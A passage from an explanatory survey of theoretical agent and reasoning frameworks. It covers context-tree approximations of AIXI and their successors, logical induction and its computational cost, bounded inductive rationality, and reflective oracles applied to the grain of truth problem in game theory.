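The main weakness is generalization, because the counts for one context provide no information about another at the same depth. Suppose each percept contains 20 random bits and a reward that depends on whether the number of ones is even. A short program describes this rule, so Solomonoff induction would learn it with few errors. A context tree needs a separate context for each of the $2^{20}$ patterns, about a million, and can only guess the reward for a pattern it hasn't seen.

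The theoretical guarantees are narrower too. Veness and colleagues show that the average squared prediction error falls roughly as $(\log n)/n$ over $n$ cycles if the environment follows fixed rules and depends only on a limited number of recent cycles. To argue that behaviour converges to optimal, they also assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, and they acknowledge that the argument is not completely rigorous. They prove that any environment meeting these conditions is equivalent to a finite Markov decision process in which the agent can always recover. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, identify this as the usual assumption of mainstream reinforcement learning, which the theory around AIXI was meant to avoid.

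MC-AIXI-CTW also cannot explore the way AIXI does, because that requires planning over the agent's whole lifetime. It plans only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, so Veness and colleagues made it explore by taking random actions, at a rate that decreases over time.

### Later versions

Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, enlarged the set of models by replacing the most recent bits with yes-or-no questions about the history, such as whether the infection rate has passed some level. With $D$ questions, the same averaging method covers about $2^{2^D}$ models in time proportional to $D$. They tested the agent on controlling a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people, using quarantine and vaccination. The agent beat U-Tree and another method based on decision trees, neither of which improved with training. But it kept vaccinating people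 after further doses had stopped helping, because none of its questions covered that.

*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) describes an agent that lets a human operator add new models while it is running. The agent weights each model by how well it predicts rewards. A new model starts as if its past errors had equalled those of the whole mixture, so it can gain weight quickly.

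Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues removed the look-ahead in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a second mixture that predicts the agent's own actions. It estimates each action's value by assuming that it will afterwards behave as predicted, then takes the best one. The second mixture learns from these choices, so the improvements accumulate. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI built on context trees beat an AIXI approximation in three environments and tied in two. Their proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's performance relied on a condition that they conjectured but did not prove. In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), Kim and Lee avoided the condition by adding occasional random actions, though this guarantees only nearly optimal behaviour.

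Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action over the next few cycles, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. They compared a version that uses context trees with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, and AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time. This shows that AIQI needs less computation, but not that it can reach higher scores, because they limited MC-AIXI-CTW to 10,000 cycles and at most 200 simulations per decision to keep the running time manageable. Veness and colleagues had needed five million cycles for near-optimal Kuhn poker.

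### Comparison with deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks to choose actions or to estimate their value. DQN does this without a model of the environment, while MuZero learns a model and searches it with Monte Carlo tree search. MuZero is therefore close to MC-AIXI-CTW in design, with a neural network in place of the context trees. MuZero also trains its network to predict the actions its search selects. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) presents Self-AIXI as the extreme case of this approach, with the search removed.

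In comparing the agents' properties, Catt and colleagues class MC-AIXI-CTW as Bayes-optimal, meaning optimal with respect to its own mixture, but not MuZero or DQN. They do not compare scores, and neither Veness and colleagues nor Kim and Lee tested against a deep network. Still, MuZero works at a much larger scale. It mastered chess, Go, shogi and Atari games, and the Atari input is a screen image of the kind that Veness and colleagues thought their agent could not handle.

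### Evidence for the theory or for the parts

Veness and colleagues showed, as they set out to, that AIXI could motivate a practical algorithm. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng go further, calling their epidemic results strong evidence that AIXI can eventually lead to useful agents. However, AIXI differs from other Bayesian agents in that its mixture contains every computable environment, and the approximations lack this feature. The error bound Veness and colleagues use holds for any countable mixture that contains a good model, however small the mixture.

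The experiments also suggest that the substituted parts matter most. In the epidemic study, the agent learned well when a specially designed procedure chose its yes-or-no questions, but with the same mixture and planner and a standard selection method, it did not improve at all. Versions of Self-AIXI and AIQI built on context trees do well on small domains, even though both drop AIXI's look-ahead and AIQI also drops the environment model.

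The results give some support to averaging over many models with more weight on simple ones. Veness and colleagues think this is one reason their agent learned faster than Active-LZ, since complex trees gain influence only once there is enough data. They did not test the weighting separately, and many Bayesian methods use it. The success of MC-AIXI-CTW is therefore mainly evidence for context tree weighting and Monte Carlo tree search. Supporting AIXI itself would require showing that agents improve as their mixture comes closer to including every program, with the planner and computing time held fixed.

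## Logical induction, or probabilities for unproved mathematics

Solomonoff induction assigns probabilities to the programs that might have produced its data, but its definition takes the output of every program as given. AIXI inherits this assumption, so its definition ignores the time needed to factor an RSA key. Real reasoners often know what to calculate without knowing the answer. Logical induction assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and a program can calculate these probabilities at each step in finite time. The program is far too slow to use, and no computable function gives the time it must run before its probabilities are accurate.

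### Uncertainty about what follows from what

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might reasonably assign a 10% probability to its being a 7, but probability theory doesn't allow this. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from ordinary arithmetic, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and it must be as certain as 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the claim that it is must have probability zero.

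The usual argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. A reasoner with limited time can't meet this standard, because a bookmaker who has calculated the answer to a mathematical question can make a sure profit from anyone who hasn't. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only betting strategies with limited computing power.

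### The criterion

Logical induction proceeds in days. By day $n$, a theorem prover has produced a finite list $D_n$ of proved statements. The reasoner then sets a price between \$0 and \$1 for a share in each mathematical statement, and a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. A trader is a program that outputs buy and sell orders for each day $n$ in a number of steps polynomial in $n$.

To value a trader's shares, we consider truth assignments, which label every statement true or false. An assignment is plausible on day $n$ if it agrees with $D_n$ and respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A share is worth \$1 in an assignment that makes its statement true and nothing in the others. Let $T_i$ be the trader's orders on day $i$, including the cash paid or received, and let $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ be the value of a set of holdings in assignment $\mathbb{W}$. The trader exploits the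 prices if the set

$$\Bigl\{\,\mathbb{W}\Bigl(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Bigr)\;:\;n\ge1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ plausible on day }n\Bigr\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. A computable sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never has more than \$5 at risk, and from then on it gains 50 cents every day. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents pays \$5. Once the prover confirms "A or B", the shares are worth at least \$10 in every plausible assignment.

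*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why the definition uses truth assignments. If a market paid out only when a proof appeared, its prices would give the probability that a statement is provable. The prices of a statement and its negation would then not have to add up to \$1 if neither had a proof.

The orders must also vary continuously with the prices. A statement can be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would profit whatever price the market set. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must make no trade at some price in between, and the market can set that price.

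### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from this criterion, usually by describing a trader that could profit without limit if the property failed. For example, prices must converge, because a trader could keep buying at 40 cents and selling at 60 if a price kept moving between the two. In the limit, the prices obey the rules of probability, every provable statement costs \$1, and every refutable one costs nothing.

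The reasoner can also learn patterns before the prover confirms them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Let $\phi_n$ be the statement that its output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2. A computer can write these statements quickly, but proving $\phi_n$ may require running the slow program for $2^n$ days. Even so, the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ tends to \$1. If it fell below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at that price, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least 5 cents and repeat. Similarly, if no method that runs as fast as the inductor can distinguish the digits of π from random digits, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents.

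Logical induction also covers Solomonoff's problem. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses a series of new symbols to stand for the bits of a data sequence, and the theory has no axioms about these symbols. The limiting price of any string of bits is at least a fixed fraction of its probability under the Solomonoff prior. The limiting prices are limit computable because each day's prices are computable and the prices converge over time.

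Logical induction gives up one reasonable condition, that a reasoner's belief in a true general claim should approach certainty as it checks all the individual cases. No computable method can meet this condition and also have consistent beliefs in the limit.

### How the algorithm sets a day's prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one from three subroutines.

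Budgeter keeps a trader from losing more than a fixed budget. Suppose the budget is \$5 and the trader has already lost \$3 in some plausible truth assignment. If today's orders would lose another \$4 in that assignment, Budgeter halves them. It scales the orders according to the worst plausible assignment, and it permanently stops a trader that had already lost its whole budget in some plausible assignment on an earlier day. As written, it finds the worst case by trying every truth assignment to the statements the trader has traded since the first day. With $m$ statements, there are up to $2^m$ assignments. A trader that trades 20 new statements a day has traded 2,000 after 100 days, so there are up to about $10^{602}$ assignments.

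TradingFirm combines the traders into one. It uses a list that pairs every program with every polynomial time limit, and on day $n$ it runs the first $n$ entries. Each trader appears with every whole-dollar budget $b$, and trader number $k$ with budget $b$ has weight $2^{-k-b}$. The firm can never lose more than

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-k-b}\,b=2$$

dollars. If any trader on the list can exploit the prices, the firm can too, because it receives a fixed share of that trader's profits and loses at most \$2 on the others. The list grows by one trader a day and includes time limits of every polynomial degree, so no single polynomial bounds the firm's daily computation.

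MarketMaker looks for prices at which the firm cannot profit. Suppose we raise the price of each statement by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, keeping the result between \$0 and \$1. If the firm buys $0.6-p$ shares of a statement at price $p$, any starting price moves to 60 cents, where the firm makes no trade. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only at \$1 and sells only at \$0, so it can't profit in any assignment.

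The algorithm accepts an approximate solution that lets the firm gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, or at most \$1 over all days. The firm therefore can't exploit the prices, and neither can any trader on the list. MarketMaker searches through all finite lists of fractional prices until it finds one that keeps the firm's gain within the daily limit. Finding approximate fixed points is a PPAD problem, so a cleverer search might still be slow.

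### The cost of one small day

Suppose the firm's orders involve 20 statements and each price has 10 bits, which allows 1,024 values.

| Quantity | Formula | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Truth assignments | $2^{20}$ | 1,048,576 |
| Candidate price lists | $1{,}024^{20}=2^{200}$ | about $1.6\times10^{60}$ |
| Pairs of a price list and an assignment | $2^{220}$ | about $1.7\times10^{66}$ |

A computer that checked $10^{18}$ pairs per second would need about $5\times10^{40}$ years to check them all. The search stops at the first acceptable list, but it tries the lists in a fixed order unrelated to which ones are likely to work. One more statement would multiply the number of pairs by 2,048. Later days generally also need finer prices, because the permitted gain halves every day and is about a ten-thousandth of a cent by day 20.

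Part of this computation is easy to avoid. The best assignment for the firm makes every statement it buys true and every statement it sells false, so MarketMaker's test needs only 20 comparisons. Budgeter has no such shortcut, because it checks only plausible assignments, and deciding whether any assignment satisfies a given list of logical conditions is NP-hard. Budgeter's scaling also depends on the prices, so the firm has to recalculate its orders for every candidate list of prices.

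Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for the whole algorithm. They say it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions, and they leave that order open.

However we choose those orders, the market needs more time than the traders. Suppose a polynomial-time program could set prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. A trader could run this program to find today's price for the statement "my price today is below 50 cents". That price determines whether the statement is true. If it is true, the trader buys a share for less than 50 cents, and the share is eventually worth \$1. If it is false, the trader sells a share for at least 50 cents and never has to pay out. By waiting for each bet to settle before making the next, the trader would make unlimited profits at limited risk.

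### No computable deadline for belief

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations, there is no general way to compute how many days to wait for provable statements to reach a high price. Suppose a function $f$ gives a deadline for each statement $\phi$ and each margin $\varepsilon$, so that if $\phi$ is provable, its price is above $1-\varepsilon$ on every day after $f(\phi,\varepsilon)$. Then $f$ is not computable. Faster hardware would shorten each day, but it would not make these deadlines computable.

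The proof uses the fact that the price of an unprovable statement can't tend to \$1. If it did, the price of the negation would tend to zero. A trader could buy one share of the negation below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on. It would spend less than \$1 in total but accumulate shares without limit, each worth \$1 in an assignment that the prover never rules out.

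Now suppose $f$ were computable. To find out whether $\phi$ is provable, we could run two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of $\phi$, and answer "yes" if one turns up.
2. Look for whole numbers $b$ and $n$ such that $n>f(\phi,1/b)$ but the price of $\phi$ on day $n$ is at most $1-1/b$, and answer "no" if such a pair turns up.

If $\phi$ is provable, the search for a proof succeeds, and the definition of $f$ guarantees that there is no missed deadline to find. If $\phi$ is unprovable, its price converges to a value below \$1, so for a large enough $b$ the price stays below $1-1/b$ from some day on, and the other search finds a missed deadline. The procedure would therefore decide, for any statement, whether it is provable, which no program can do for a theory of this kind.

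Logical induction shares this weakness with any program that simply lists proofs. Such a program has no computable deadline either, because a computable limit on the length of the shortest proof would again let us decide what is provable. For the same reason, no trained network can have a computable deadline for proving every provable statement it receives.

### Stronger traders on later days

The polynomial time limit for traders matters less than it seems. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* shows that the prices from days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on alone, the $n$th being day $2^{2^n}$, form a logical inductor against traders that may use exponential time.

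Suppose an exponential-time trader could exploit this thinned-out market, using at most $c\cdot2^{n^c}$ steps on day $n$ for some constant $c$. We could then build a trader for the original market that places the first trader's day-$n$ orders on day $2^{2^n}$ and does nothing on all other days. Because $2^n$ grows faster than $n^c$, $c\cdot2^{n^c}$ is less than the day number $2^{2^n}$ once $n$ is large enough. The new trader therefore runs in polynomial time and exploits the original market, which contradicts the assumption that the original market was a logical inductor.

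The same argument works for other pairs of time limits. It doesn't reduce the computation a strong inductor needs, since the tenth day kept is day $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$. The argument also doesn't work in reverse. If exponential-time traders can't exploit the prices on days 4, 16, 256 and so on, the prices on the days between them may still fail to converge.

### Whether the guarantees apply at finite times

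A common criticism of logical induction is that its guarantees don't constrain the prices on any particular day. Suppose we stopped adding traders after number $10^{100}$. Every theorem that relies on resisting all polynomial-time traders would fail. But day $n$ uses only the first $n$ traders, so the prices would be the same through day $10^{100}$, and nobody could run the algorithm long enough to see a difference.

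The order in which traders are listed also doesn't affect the theorems, since every trader eventually joins, even if the first trillion are useless. But it would matter a great deal to anyone who ran the algorithm. Statisticians who choose among models of increasing complexity start with the simple ones, because this keeps the error small when data are limited. The logical induction criterion doesn't require simple traders to come first.

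One reply is that Bayesian learning has the same limitation. How fast it converges depends on the prior probability of the correct hypothesis, and no learner can tell two hypotheses apart before their predictions differ. There also can't be a day by which every trader has stopped profiting, because a trader's program can contain any number of facts that the market hasn't yet discovered. We can instead ask for a limit on each trader's total profit, like the regret bounds of online learning, which limit a learner's total loss compared with a given expert's.

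Garrabrant and colleagues' construction does provide such a limit. Let $V$ be the profit of trader number $k$ with budget $b$ in some plausible assignment. The firm's profit there is at least $2^{-k-b}V-2$, and MarketMaker keeps it below \$1, so

$$V<3\cdot2^{k+b}$$

For trader number 10 with a budget of \$1, the limit is \$6,144. If the trader never loses and earns at least 10 cents from each mispriced statement, the market makes fewer than 61,440 such mistakes. If the trader can reinvest its winnings and double its money each time, it can do so at most 12 times. Solomonoff induction has a similar limit on its wrong guesses.

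The limit is much weaker for traders far down the list. If we list programs in order of length, a 100-bit trader is at about position $2^{100}$, so its weight is only about $2^{-2^{100}}$ and it doesn't start trading until around day $10^{30}$. Better weights, based on program length as in the Solomonoff prior, would let the same trader double its money only about 100 times. Even then, the limit would restrict only how many mistakes occur, not when, so they could all come after the last day anyone runs the program.

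The criticism is therefore correct about the criterion, which implies nothing about any finite period, but too strong for the algorithm, which limits each trader's profits from the day it joins. Those limits are useful only if a trader near the top of the list detects the patterns we care about. One polynomial-time trader can check many patterns at once, but nobody has shown which order of traders would work well in practice.

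### Bounded inductive rationality

Logical induction assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions. Adding a rule that picks the action with the highest expected reward fails if the reward depends on how the agent reasons. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example with two options. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose the safe option would expect 1 from the other and switch, but if it knew it would switch, it would expect 0.

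Their theory avoids asking what an untaken option would have paid. The agent faces a series of decision problems with rewards between 0 and 1. In each one it chooses an option and estimates the reward. It considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- On average, in the limit, its estimates are no higher than the rewards it receives.
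- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have evidence against it. It must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendation, and the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In the example, one hypothesis always recommends the safe option and promises a reward of 0.5. The agent always receives that reward when it follows the recommendation, so it can never have evidence against the hypothesis. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.5 from some point on, and its average reward must be too, so it must choose the safe option almost every time. The conditions also determine how the agent handles a series of bets on distant binary digits of π. If it can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to bet on a digit when the alternative is a sure payment below 0.5, and to take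 the payment when it is higher.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so one that has lost its money can eventually bid again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time.

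This needs much less computation than logical induction, because an auction requires no fixed point and no truth assignments. If every hypothesis runs in time of order $g(t)$ on round $t$, the agent can run in time of order $g(t)q(t)$, where $q$ is a computable function that grows without limit but as slowly as we like. With $q(t)=\log_2\log_2 t$, the extra factor is only about 5 on round one billion, but the agent then has time to run only about five hypotheses that use their full time allowance. A slower-growing $q$ reduces the computation per round but delays the testing of new hypotheses, so the finite-time criticism applies here too.

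The extra factor can be tiny, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it can't disappear if the agent infinitely often has at least two options and an estimate below 1. If the agent ran within the hypotheses' own time limit, one hypothesis could simulate it, always recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never gather the evidence to reject the hypothesis.

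Oesterheld and colleagues don't try to say how an agent should spend ten hours of computing time on one problem, or what odds it should offer on one conjecture, and they argue that no theory can do this in general. Their theory's guarantees hold only in the limit, and the researchers leave open whether it can help anyone build better real systems. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) compares the auction to earlier, practical reinforcement learning systems in which the highest bidder controls the next action, and groups both theories with these systems as ways of using markets to model agents with limited computing power.

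### Use in theory and in trained models

Garrabrant and colleagues hoped engineers would borrow the idea of combining many small strategies that each correct one kind of inconsistency, but they did not intend logical inductors themselves for practical use. Ten years later, the main use of logical inductors is still theoretical. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one way to improve on agents such as FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. FairBot either finds a proof within its time limit or it doesn't, while a logical inductor could give a probability of cooperation during the search.

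*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) applies a much simpler version of the idea to language models. If a model assigns 60% probability to a statement and 60% to its negation, a trader can sell one share of each for a total of \$1.20 and will have to pay out exactly \$1. Dragonevskiy limits traders to bets on at most $k$ related statements. Checking whether a set of probabilities is fully consistent is NP-complete, but for a fixed $k$ the number of combinations is polynomial in the number of statements. With 20 statements, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, compared with over a million truth assignments.

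In tests, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters gave nearly consistent probabilities as long as the question format stayed the same. Traders could make guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked by betting on statements and their negations, or on the same statement in different formats. Training a model against such traders reduced the profits from negations about a hundredfold, but in half the runs the model's answers became uninformative. Adding a term that rewarded calibration fixed this without reducing accuracy. However, the 7-billion-parameter model's low inconsistency came with near-maximal confidence on most questions, and the training did not reduce factual errors.

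Dragonevskiy also proves that more data and larger models can't remove all of this inconsistency. Suppose authors who assert a claim write half of the training text, including 60% of the formal text and 40% of the informal text, and authors who deny it write the rest. A model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 60% when asked formally and 40% when asked informally. A trader can buy at 40 cents, sell at 60 and make 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. Resistance to traders is a poor guide to such a model's behaviour, because training rewards accurate prediction of the text without ever comparing the two answers.

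Trained models can also estimate, without a market, their chances of solving open mathematical problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and to give a probability of success for each. The probabilities were numerically inaccurate but correct in direction. The model did not have a fixed computing budget for each problem, so the results don't measure its chance of success for a given amount of computation.

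## Reflective oracles, for reasoners that model equally powerful reasoners

Solomonoff induction can predict every computable source, AIXI considers every computable environment, and no polynomial-time trader can exploit a logical inductor. Each of these reasoners needs more computation than anything its guarantee covers, so the guarantees don't apply in a world that contains a second reasoner of the same kind. For example, AIXI's mixture contains only environments that a program can simulate. No program can simulate AIXI, so an environment containing another AIXI is generally missing from the mixture.

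A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that removes this gap. Both the reasoner and every program it considers as a possible opponent can consult the oracle, so the possible opponents include reasoners of the same kind.

### The grain of truth problem

Suppose two players know each other's programs and run them to predict each other's moves. The first then simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither ever moves. Giving both players a halting oracle doesn't help, because programs with a halting oracle cannot in general predict other programs that have one. Game theorists usually avoid this regress by assuming that the players choose a Nash equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, argues that this assumption does not explain why players would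 learn to play any particular equilibrium.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever and see each other's actions. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies and plays a best response to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer showed that if every prior gives positive probability to the strategies that the others actually use, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. They called this condition on the priors a grain of truth.

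The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Every strategy in the class defects forever once the opponent defects. Until then, one strategy always cooperates, and for each round $t$ there is another that cooperates only until round $t$ and then defects forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the class.

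Adding the missing response to the class does not solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that a new strategy for one player changes the other's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may again be outside the class. Including all possible strategies also fails, because there are uncountably many and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them.

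### What the oracle answers

A question to a reflective oracle consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$. It asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. The program may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. Let $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)$ be the probability that $T$ outputs 1 when it uses oracle $O$. The oracle is reflective if it obeys two rules for every question:

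- If $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)>p$, it always answers yes.
- If $\lambda_T^O(0\mid x)>1-p$, it always answers no.

If neither rule applies, the oracle may answer yes, no, or at random with a fixed probability. This happens when $T$ outputs 1 with probability exactly $p$, and can also happen when $T$ sometimes runs forever. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer yes for $p$ below 0.3 and no for $p$ above 0.5, but may answer either way or randomize in between. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the oracle has a single cut-off between 0.3 and 0.5 and may randomize only at that cut-off. The oracle in effect divides the remaining probability of 0.2 between the two outputs. A program can find the cut-off to within a millionth by asking 20 questions, halving the range each time.

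The diagonal argument fails because the oracle can randomize. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. To be consistent, the oracle must answer yes exactly half the time, which makes the program output 1 with probability 1/2.

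### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, Anna and Ben each choose heads or tails. Anna wins if the choices match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose each player's program asks the oracle whether the other plays heads with probability above 1/2. If the answer is yes, Anna plays heads and Ben plays tails.

If Ben played heads more than half the time, the oracle would always answer yes to Anna, who would always play heads. The oracle would then always answer yes to Ben, who would always play tails, contradicting the assumption. If he played heads less than half the time, Anna would always play tails and Ben would always play heads, which is also a contradiction. Ben must therefore play heads with probability exactly 1/2, and the same reasoning applies to Anna. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and the oracle produces it by answering both questions at random.

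The oracle's probabilities can differ from the thresholds in the questions. Suppose Anna wins \$3 for a match on heads and \$1 for a match on tails. She now prefers heads if Ben plays it more than a quarter of the time, so her question uses a threshold of 1/4. By the same argument, Ben plays heads a quarter of the time and Anna plays it half the time. The oracle must answer yes to Ben's question with probability 3/4, although his threshold is still 1/2.

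The same method works for any choice between two actions $a$ and $b$ with values $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ between 0 and 1. The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12(V(a)-V(b)+1)$ and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds 1/2. If the values are 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the player takes $a$. If the values are equal, either answer leads to an optimal action. The player therefore never has to confirm a tie, the requirement that placed exact AIXI's choices so high in the arithmetical hierarchy.

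Leike and colleagues also show that a program with access to the oracle can serve as a universal mixture over all such programs. The class of strategies these programs compute therefore contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class itself, which solves the grain of truth problem.

### Why a consistent oracle exists

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist, using a fixed-point theorem as the proof for logical inductors does. Suppose we guess the oracle's probability of answering yes to every question, and also guess the output probabilities of every program from every point in its run. We then revise the guesses:

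- If a program's guessed probability of outputting 1 is above $p$, the oracle's answer for threshold $p$ becomes yes. If it is below $p$, the answer becomes no. If it equals $p$, any probability of yes is acceptable.
- The guess for a program that is about to take an ordinary step becomes the guess for the point it reaches next. Before a coin toss or a question to the oracle, it becomes the average over the two results, weighted by their probabilities.
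- A program that is about to output a symbol outputs it with probability 1.

A set of guesses describes a reflective oracle if some acceptable revision leaves it unchanged. A 1952 theorem by Ky Fan guarantees that such a set exists, provided that the average of any two acceptable revisions is also acceptable, among other conditions. The oracle must be able to randomize because, if it could answer only yes or no at the threshold, the average of those two answers would not be acceptable and the theorem would not apply.

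### Limit-computable and harder oracles

The fixed-point proof gives no method for finding an oracle. Leike and colleagues provided one by searching through finite approximations. They list all possible questions. A stage-$k$ approximation covers the first $k$ questions and gives each a probability of yes that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$. To test it, the search runs the programs in those questions for at most $k$ steps, stops any run that asks a question outside the approximation, and checks the oracle's two rules against the outputs found so far. The search proceeds as follows:

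1. Choose a stage-$k$ approximation that passes the test.
2. Look for a stage-$(k+1)$ approximation that also passes and changes the earlier probabilities by at most $2^{-k-1}$.
3. If there is none, go back and try another approximation at an earlier stage.

Rounding a true reflective oracle gives an approximation that passes the test at every stage, so the search always has an approximation left to try. Each stage has only finitely many approximations, so the search changes its choice at that stage only finitely often. The approximations therefore converge to a reflective oracle, so that oracle is limit computable.

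The search is too slow to be practical. At stage 10 there are already $1{,}025^{10}$ possible approximations, about $10^{30}$. There is also no general way to know when an answer is final, because an approximation may pass many stages and then fail when some program produces its first output.

No reflective oracle is computable, so a search can at best converge to one in the limit. Suppose a program could calculate an oracle's answer probabilities to any accuracy. We could then write a program P that calculates, without consulting the oracle, the probability that the oracle answers yes when asked whether P outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. P outputs 0 if the calculated probability is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Because P always halts and tosses no coins, the oracle must answer this question with a definite yes or no. A rough calculation is enough to tell which, so P does the opposite and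 makes the oracle's answer wrong, contradicting the assumption.

Some reflective oracles are not even limit computable. The rules don't restrict an oracle's cut-offs for a program that runs forever on every input, so an oracle may set the cut-off for input $n$ to 1 if the $n$-th program halts on every input and to 0 otherwise. Approximating this oracle in the limit would settle a $\Pi^0_2$-complete problem in the limit, which is impossible. Wyeth and colleagues show that, for any probability distribution over sequences, some reflective oracle makes that distribution computable.

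### A version small enough to compute

An oracle for a finite list of programs is computable if the programs always halt within a fixed number of steps and query the oracle only about programs on the list. Together they can make only a finite number $m$ of queries. The answer to each is always yes, always no, or possibly random because of an exact tie, which gives $3^m$ cases. In each case, the programs' output probabilities are polynomials in the unknown answer probabilities, so Alfred Tarski's method for polynomial equations and inequalities can determine whether the case has a solution.

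Matching pennies has two questions, which give nine cases, and only the one with two ties is consistent. Twenty questions would give about 3.5 billion cases.

This small oracle is an exact part of a full one. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if the programs in a set query the oracle only about each other, any oracle that is consistent for them extends to a full reflective oracle. By contrast, later stages of the search by Leike and colleagues can overturn an earlier approximation.

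To preserve the grain of truth, however, the list must also include the players' own predictors. A predictor that goes through all programs of up to $l$ bits one by one needs at least $2^l$ steps per prediction, the same exponential factor as in AIXItl.

### Learning to play against equals

If the players know each other's programs, a reflective oracle lets each of them play a best response to the others, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Proving the same for players who have to learn about each other requires stronger results.

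The 2016 paper asserted that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to a known, repeated game, but Wyeth and colleagues were the first to construct the class of strategies explicitly and prove that the theorem applies. They also extended the oracle from two possible outputs to any finite number, so that players with different sets of actions can share it. Their theorem implies that Bayesian players of matching pennies who care mainly about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a best response that involves no randomness, but here the random choices come from the oracle, which breaks exact ties.

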